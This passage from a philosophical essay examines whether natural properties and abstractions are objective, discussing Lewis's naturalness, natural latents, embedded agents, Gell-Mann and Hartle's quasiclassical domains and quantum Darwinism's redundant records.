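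The ordinary interpretation gets longer as the perfectly natural properties move further down. In a world exactly like ours except that its quarks consist of smaller particles, these properties are one level further down, so the definitions of "cat" and "human" are longer, though people there live and talk just as we do. With enough extra levels, the ordinary interpretation becomes longer than m. Lewis's measure then favours m, so people in that world are referring to integers when they talk about their cats.

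Williams calls these *Pythagorean worlds*. He finds it incredible that such a change, far below the level of atoms, could change what people are talking about. Worse, nobody knows how deep the levels must go before the best interpretation of our words makes them refer to numbers, so for all we know, our own world is already Pythagorean.

In *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, Drobňák (2022) replies that the interpretation in terms of numbers isn't independent of the fundamental properties, and that Lewis's criterion can exclude it if applied properly. Williams's argument needs that independence, because m has to stay fixed as the number of levels grows. Defeating the argument would require showing that the list of numbers becomes more complex to specify as the physics gets deeper, and it is hard to see why it would, since the list mentions no particles.

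Williams himself suggests giving up the assumption that perfectly natural properties exist only at the most fundamental level. If some exist at the scale of cats, extra levels underneath don't lengthen the definition of "cat". He considers this a large metaphysical commitment to make for the sake of a problem about meaning. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) compares this solution with two others. One takes "more natural than" as basic, so the length of a definition no longer matters, and the other measures simplicity by our own standards, which makes the ranking depend on us.

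### One ranking for many jobs

Wolfgang Schwarz thinks this is an objection to a theory Lewis never held. *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (2006) points out that in Lewis's main writings on language, conventions settle what whole sentences mean. For example, people say "it's raining" when it is raining, and everyone knows this. Naturalness then extends the pattern to sentences too long for anyone to use, and it also helps to determine the content of thoughts. Schwarz reads Lewis's paper on Putnam as a repair of someone else's theory, and he repeats the argument in *Against Magnetism* (2013). In *Lewis on magnetism*, his reply to two critics of that paper, he considers a version in which naturalness only breaks ties between grammars that give every sentence the same truth conditions, and he asks what problem that would solve. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory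 of Meaning*, is more accepting of the usual reading. He thinks a good rule of thumb is that a predicate means the most natural property that roughly fits its use.

The dispute matters beyond the history of philosophy because Schwarz also doubts that naturalness contributes much to the theory of thought. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. Her behaviour would be the same if she wanted a soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking. Naturalness rules out that desire, but so does the ordinary assumption that people want roughly what other people want. The assumption also rules out a desire for a saucer of mud, which naturalness can't do because mud is about as natural as soup. If Schwarz is right, the content of our thoughts depends in large part on comparison with other people, and the objective ranking of properties adds little.

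In 2013 Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne raised a more general doubt, listing the jobs that philosophers give to naturalness and asking whether any single ranking could do enough of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* mentions laws, causation, events, mental content and Lewis's account of how some facts depend on others. Philosophers also use naturalness to explain resemblance and the choice between green and grue.

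Two of the jobs easily conflict. If "electron" is on the basic list, "not an electron" has one of the shortest possible definitions, but a chair and a galaxy don't resemble each other just because neither is an electron. "Cat" has a very long definition, yet cats are very much alike. So "not an electron" ranks far above "cat" by shortness of definition but far below it by resemblance. A defender could accept several rankings, each of them objective, but would then have to say for what purpose one variable is more natural than another, which is again a choice of query.

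### Laws that choose their own vocabulary

Lewis's account of laws shows why he needed a privileged vocabulary. He says that the laws of nature are the regularities in the system of truths that best combines simplicity with strength (how much information it gives about the world). But for any system, we can define a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where the system is true and to nothing in other worlds. The single axiom "everything is F" then has the same content as the whole system. With a suitable F, a theory could be as strong as possible and still perfectly simple, and every regularity would count as a law. Lewis prevents this by requiring the axioms to refer only to perfectly natural properties.

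The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to this solution because physicists might one day have a theory that passes every test and is as simple and strong as anyone could wish, but whose basic terms don't match the perfectly natural properties. On Lewis's account, that theory could give the wrong laws, and no experiment would reveal the mistake.

Barry Loewer's *package deal* account, published in 2007, removes the gap. Lewis had already used that phrase for the way physicists discover laws and natural properties together, as when they posited the quark colours to state the laws in which those colours appear. Loewer turns this into a definition by comparing whole packages, each with a vocabulary and a set of axioms. The best package by the standards of physics determines both the laws and the fundamental properties. "Everything is F" loses because a physicist can't predict anything with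 it unless she already knows what F involves.

This makes the choice of package depend on observers' standards, which come from scientific practice. A community that valued simplicity less might choose another package. The world still determines how well each package meets a given set of standards, so if one package came out best under every reasonable set, the dependence would make no practical difference. Nobody can check whether one does yet, because nobody has the final candidates.

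In 2009 Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender went further, proposing that you first choose a list of kinds and then compare only the systems that use it. The best one gives the laws relative to that list. There are laws for pressure, volume and temperature, and others for predators and prey. This explains how ecology can have laws even though nobody will ever define "predator" in terms of quarks. It also means that a list containing grue has its own laws, and the reason to ignore them is that they don't interest us. Similarly, in Shalizi and Moore's account, part of the result depends on the investigator and part on the system being studied.

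*No Work For a Theory of Universals* (Eddon and Meacham, 2015) classifies and assesses accounts of this family, then proposes revising Lewis's other theories, including his theory of reference, so that none of them needs perfectly natural properties. If the revision succeeds, it makes the strongest argument for an observer-free ranking much weaker, since that argument is that so much of philosophy depends on the ranking.

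### What natural latents supply and what they assume

Williams ended his paper by asking for another objective way to tell interesting large-scale properties from gerrymandered ones, one that doesn't appeal to anybody's intentions or to extra metaphysics. Natural latents are a good candidate. In the box of helium, temperature passes their test, and the count of left-moving electrons and right-moving up quarks fails it. Once you know how much helium is in the box, knowing the count in one corner gives you practically no information about the count in the other. The test doesn't depend on the length of a definition or on how many levels of particles there are. If quarks had parts, the two corners would still share the one bit that distinguishes 290 from 310 kelvin.

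Natural latents don't solve Goodman's riddle, however. Suppose you don't yet know what colour emeralds are. Let X1 be the emeralds examined before the date and X2 the rest. If you expect all emeralds to have the same colour, the shared summary is that colour. If someone else expects them to be either all grue or all bleen, her shared summary is which of these they are. Both summaries are exact natural latents. The two of you will agree about every emerald examined before the date, then make opposite predictions about the next one. The definition of a natural latent takes a probability distribution as given, and the choice between green and grue is part of that distribution.

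The definition of natural latents also takes the division into variables as given, and Lewis's and Sider's theories could help supply it. Someone who thinks the positions in the tube are part of the world's structure has a reason to start from them rather than from their sum and difference. Naturalness would then supply the variables, and statistical structure would determine which summaries of them are worth having. Each theory would make up for a weakness in the other, because length of definition works worst for properties like temperature, and natural latents don't explain where the variables come from. How much natural latents need from metaphysics varies, and in a gas almost any sensible choice of variables will do.

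This arrangement depends on physics providing one best list of fundamental variables. The Ising row of magnets suggests that it may not, because the row has two local descriptions, and each set of magnets has an equally short definition in terms of the other. If a whole universe had two such descriptions, Lewis would have to say either that they tied or that one was more natural, although no measurement could show which. In his account of laws, when several systems tie for best, only the regularities found in all of them count as laws. If the same rule applied to properties, the energies of such a universe would be natural, because both descriptions give the same ones, but its division into parts would not.

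## Observers as physical parts of the world

Lewis tried to rank properties without mentioning observers. Another reply to the critic treats the observer as part of what physics describes. The person measuring the helium's temperature has eyes, a memory and reasons for caring about the gas, and all of these consist of atoms too. If her sensors and goals determine which summary she uses, that is another fact about the world, and nobody has chosen the summary from outside it.

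### Two premises about bodies

The reply rests on two claims about any physical observer. First, its sensors couple locally. A thermometer responds to the gas that touches it, and an eye responds to the light that enters it. Second, a body lasts only if it tracks quantities that stay steady long enough to guide it. An animal could not steer by the velocity of a single air molecule, because collisions would change that velocity within a nanosecond. If both claims hold, the physics that governs the gas also limits how any observer can coarse-grain it.

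*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two kinds of agent. One is like a video game player, who sees the game only through a screen, acts on it only through a controller, and can hold all of it in mind. The other is inside the world it acts on. It has no well-defined inputs and outputs, is smaller than the world, can reason about itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else.

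Size alone forces an agent to summarize a system larger than itself. A complete description of the helium takes about 22 bits per atom, or 2 × 10^24 bits in total, so even a memory with as many atoms as the gas would have to store 22 bits on each one. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth claims that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. He also thought early on that some abstractions, such as those used for fluid flow, are natural independently of any observer. If you divide a fluid into small cells and record the average density and momentum in each, you can predict a cell's next values from its neighbours. If you also record how skewed the particles' speeds are, you may need still more statistics to predict the skew. If you stop recording some cells, your predictions for the others get worse.

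Requiring a map to be small doesn't determine what it should keep, though. One of the problems on Wentworth's list is to build the smallest map that still answers a given class of queries, so the queries must still be specified. According to the embedded reply, the agent's goals specify them.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle gave the reply an evolutionary form in *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology* (2018), which they wrote around 1990. Quantum mechanics allows many sets of alternative histories of the universe. Only some of these sets *decohere*, meaning that their histories don't interfere with each other and so can have ordinary probabilities. A decohering set whose histories mostly follow classical laws is a *quasiclassical domain*. Gell-Mann and Hartle use the term *information gathering and utilizing system*, or IGUS, for anything that observes its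 surroundings, makes predictions with some crude theory and acts on them. People, bacteria and certain computers qualify. Gell-Mann and Hartle prefer to say that an IGUS evolves to exploit a quasiclassical domain, rather than that it chooses its variables. It can make predictions only about decohering variables, and the quasiclassical ones are regular enough for simple models to work.

Their main candidates for such variables are the amounts of energy, momentum and other conserved quantities in small volumes. Very small volumes are too erratic to predict, and very large ones discard predictable detail. In the helium, a cube 10 nanometres wide contains about 25 atoms, and the number typically fluctuates by 20 per cent as atoms come and go. A cube one micrometre wide contains about 25 million, and the number fluctuates by 0.02 per cent. A wide range of sizes lies between the two extremes, and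 physics doesn't determine which to use.

The evolutionary story is believable but largely untested. In *Quantum Cosmology*, Hartle himself calls it a "plausible conjecture". The premise about bodies is also too strong, since a rock lasts for millions of years without tracking anything. It should cover only bodies that survive by predicting. Gell-Mann and Hartle mention the physicist W. Unruh's suggestion that some adaptive systems might not use prediction and might work in a highly quantum-mechanical way. They add that such systems would be very different from anything we know.

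### A game with two players

The critic in *Abstractions are not Natural* uses a small game to argue that goals determine abstractions. The board has 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the pixel under it. After a million steps the player gets a score, and the board resets to a random pattern. System A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. System B scores for white pixels on the outer rim and black ones in the inner 4 × 4 square. If both must use short programs, the critic expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "rim" and "middle".

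A reader answered that you first have to decide where nature ends. To see what difference this makes, suppose two coin flips before each game decide which colour the player wants in each of its two regions.

If the players are outside nature, nature consists only of the board. Independent coin flips set the board's 36 pixels at the start, so no pixel gives any information about another, and none of the four regions is natural.

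Suppose the players' machinery is part of nature but the experimenter sets their goals, which is close to how the critic describes the case. The natural regions then depend on an input from outside nature. With A's goal, the top left corner ends up sharing one bit with its diagonal neighbour, because both are in the top half, and none with the bottom right corner. With B's goal, the two corners share one bit, because both are on the rim, and the diagonal neighbour shares none with either.

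If everything is inside the world, including the goals, then that input is a fact about the world. In a world that contains A and not B, the halves are natural and the rim isn't. Anyone who looks at enough finished boards can discover this without caring about the score. The halves would be just as visible if A's program had a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares and no representation of a half. So an abstraction can be natural in a world even if the player doesn't use it.

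The reader also thought that putting the goals inside but leaving out how the players decide gave the same answer as putting everything inside. That holds only if the players are competent, because a player that wanted a black top half but flipped pixels at random would leave no pattern.

The reader then put both systems on the same board and argued that all four regions become natural because each player has to predict the other. This seems right, although the board shows a different division. With the original goals, both players want the eight pixels in the upper part of the middle black and the ten on the lower part of the rim white. They disagree on the other 18, which keep changing. An onlooker would first notice two stable areas and a changing one, and would need the players' own regions to explain them.

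This helps the defender less than it seems to, because once goals count as part of nature, any region becomes natural in a world with the right player. The board has about 69 billion possible regions, and for each one there could be a player that cares about it. The reader accepts that honeybee dances are natural abstractions for anybody trying to understand bees, but only "in a trivial way".

### Records in many places

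Observers with different goals might still agree about many things because the same evidence reaches all of them. The physicist Wojciech Zurek developed this idea under the name *quantum Darwinism*. On this account, a fact about a system is objective when many separate fragments of the environment each carry a record of it, so that many observers can find it out independently without disturbing the system. Robin Blume-Kohout and Zurek stress in *Quantum Darwinism* that this redundancy "is not dependent on actual observers"; it concerns what observers could find out if there were any.

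Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated the redundancy for a small sphere lit from one direction. The sphere starts in an equal superposition of two nearby positions, so there is one bit to learn, namely which position. Light scatters off it slightly differently in the two cases. A single photon carries almost no information about the position, but many photons together carry a lot. The *decoherence time* τ_D is roughly how long the light takes to destroy the superposition. After a time t much longer than this, somebody who collects a fraction f of the photons, less than half, has information

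I(f) ≈ ln 2 − ½ exp(−f t/τ_D)

where ln 2 is one bit in the units physicists use. Suppose 1,000 decoherence times have passed. A thousandth of the photons gives about 0.7 bits, two thousandths give 0.9, and a hundredth gives practically the whole bit. So about 500 people could each take their own share of the photons and learn 90 per cent of what there is to know about the position.

More generally, if each observer may miss a fraction δ of the bit, the number of separate records is

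R = (t/τ_D) / ln[1/(2δ ln 2)]

The number of records grows in proportion to time and depends only weakly on δ, the fraction of the information that observers may miss. Lowering δ from 10 per cent to 1 per cent cuts the number by about half. For a grain of dust one micrometre across in sunlight, Riedel and Zurek find about 100 million records after a microsecond.

The result depends on which directions the light comes from. If it arrives equally from all directions, the superposition still disappears, but the photons hold no redundant record, because their directions, which would carry the information, are already as random as they can be. Riedel and Zurek consider perfectly uniform light very unnatural and expect ordinary lighting to reduce the redundancy only modestly.

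Redundancy is also rare among all possible states. In *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022), Zurek contrasts the states that decoherence produces with random ones. In a random state, you have to collect about half of the environment to learn what the system is doing, so there are at most two records. Redundancy is therefore a real feature of particular situations. This supports the defender, because light carries the grain's position everywhere, so observers with very different eyes can all learn where it is.

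### Who divides up the environment

To count records, somebody has to divide the environment into fragments. In *Redundant Records of the Past*, Strasberg (2026) explicitly takes this division as given, for example by locality.

His simplest example shows that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. A system of one qubit interacts with four others and leaves a copy of its state in each, so that all five are 0 or all five are 1. Each of the four is a record, so the redundancy is four. The same four qubits can also be described by the state of the first and whether each of the others matches it. Only the first of these variables contains a record. The other three are always "yes", which reveals nothing about the system, so the redundancy is one.

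The defender can answer that no ordinary observer has direct access to the second set of variables. If the four qubits are photons flying off in different directions, one eye catches one of them, and checking whether two match requires catching both. This is a good answer for photons, and Riedel and Zurek's result depends only on how many photons each observer collects, not on which ones. But the answer relies on locality, which is the first premise of the embedded reply, so quantum Darwinism can't be independent evidence for that premise.

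The choice of sensor matters even after the fragments are chosen. In the calculation for the sphere, photons change direction when they scatter but keep their energy. A detector that measured only their colour would give no information about the sphere's position, even if it caught every photon. This illustrates Strasberg's broader complaint that observers can't measure everything in a fragment, so redundancy is "necessary but not sufficient for objectivity". His own definition of a record requires choosing a particular local measurement.

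Strasberg also doubts that quantum Darwinism explains most of the records we rely on. Its usual models need finely tuned interactions, which few natural systems have, and they don't let the environment settle into thermal equilibrium. They also describe only records of a system's present state, whereas a dinosaur bone shows that dinosaurs once existed. He proposes counting redundant records of past events instead, and finds that a wider range of models produces them. He hopes this framework will help to answer the open question of how common redundancy is in nature.

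### Picking out the observer

The embedded reply refers to eyes, memories and bodies, which are all large-scale things. Finding an eye in a list of particle positions requires already knowing how to group the particles. The reply is therefore circular, because it uses the observer to justify the coarse-graining that was needed to find the observer.

Hartle's own descriptions show the circularity. In *What are the Realities* (2021), he describes IGUSes as emergent features of the quasiclassical realm, his later name for the domain. In *Equivalent Sets of Histories and Multiple Quasiclassical Realms*, he and Gell-Mann introduce a special name for IGUSes that belong entirely to the usual realm, and say that any histories describing them must be coarse-grainings of that realm. Such observers therefore use its variables partly by definition.

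Fay Dowker and Adrian Kent argue in *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics* that Gell-Mann and Hartle are trying to maintain two incompatible lines of argument. *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics* identifies a similar conflict between Gell-Mann and Hartle's equal treatment of all consistent sets of histories and their claim to explain why we find ourselves in a quasiclassical one. The paper adds that nobody can make "IGUS" precise, and that the idea should play no fundamental role in a scientific theory.

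When the observer is part of the system, we also lose a familiar way of choosing between descriptions. A ruler held against the tube measures positions, not sums and differences, so an outside instrument can give us a reason to prefer one description. Gell-Mann and Hartle point out that you can transform a set of histories into another with the same probabilities, but about extremely complicated mixtures of quantities from all over the universe. When nothing is outside, the transformation applies to the instruments too. Gell-Mann and Hartle accept that "physically distinct situations" may then mean something different.

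The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale for any single agent. Wentworth imagines the universe as a giant circuit and draws a box around a piece that takes in information, computes, and outputs a decision that serves some goal. A reader asked whether the box should include a knee reflex, or a bedroom arranged to encourage reading. Wentworth replied that the edge is fuzzy on the input side, where the agent might begin at the eye or at the optic nerve. On the output side, he counts whatever you assume you control when you plan, which can include your car while you drive. This rule is workable, but it relies on the agent's plans to decide where the agent ends.

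A Markov blanket separates inside from outside without mentioning observers, so it seems to give a boundary that doesn't depend on them. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues criticize a theory of living systems that uses blankets this way. They argue that blankets are a tool for reasoning with a statistical model, and that the mathematics alone doesn't show they are real boundaries between an organism and its surroundings. In the row of masses on springs, for example, every mass except the two at the ends is a blanket, but none of them is the boundary of an organism.

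The circle isn't necessarily vicious. One test is whether a coarse-graining contains bodies that survive by tracking its variables. Most ways of grouping particles would fail, because nothing in them would last long enough to track anything, much as Cotler and colleagues argued about randomly chosen divisions. Passing would therefore set a coarse-graining apart from most others, but several could pass. Hartle and Gell-Mann (2021) write in *A Measure of Classicality* that our universe could exhibit many types of quasiclassical realm, with different variables and levels of detail.

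One could also break the circle with a standard that doesn't mention observers, such as whether a fluid's future density and momentum can be predicted from their present values. Gell-Mann and Hartle hoped to use the universe's initial state and dynamics to calculate how classical each set of histories is. If one group of nearly equivalent sets scored far above the rest, it would be the quasiclassical domain whatever anybody thought, but they hadn't found a measure that satisfied them. A satisfactory measure would select the variables without needing observers to justify them. So the circularity objection succeeds against using observers as the foundation, but it does less damage to the evolutionary explanation of why creatures like us, once they exist, use the variables they do.

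### Choices that physics explains

Even if the circle were solved and physics fully explained why each observer uses its own summary, the summaries would still depend on the observer. Systems A and B, for example, would still divide the same board differently.

The defender can reply that relations between a system and its observers are facts too. The same bar of chocolate can poison a dog and leave a person unharmed, and that is a fact about chocolate, dogs and people. Similarly, a black-and-white camera and a colour camera suit different summaries, and anyone can work out which summary suits which camera. This is a good reply to the charge that summaries are arbitrary, but it gives up the claim that the system alone determines the summary. It also doesn't show that different observers will converge on the same summary. Wentworth needs his separate argument about generally capable agents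 for that.

The Greenwich meridian shows how much the reply establishes. The Earth's rotation doesn't single out a prime meridian, but if people count as part of the Earth, a visitor from another planet could find the Greenwich meridian in their charts and time signals, and would need it to predict the positions ships report. It is then an objective fact that people measure longitude from Greenwich, but this gives the visitor no reason to regard Greenwich as a better starting point than Lima.

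Some summaries also change the thing they summarize, because the observers who use them are part of it. Wentworth's example is a traffic map that recommends a quiet road, which fills up when enough drivers follow the advice. He suggests that the map could spread its recommendations randomly over several routes. Other summaries become true because people use them. "Oncoming cars will pass on my right" is a reliable prediction in Britain and a dangerously wrong one in France because drivers in each country act on a shared expectation, though the physics of cars and roads is the same in both.
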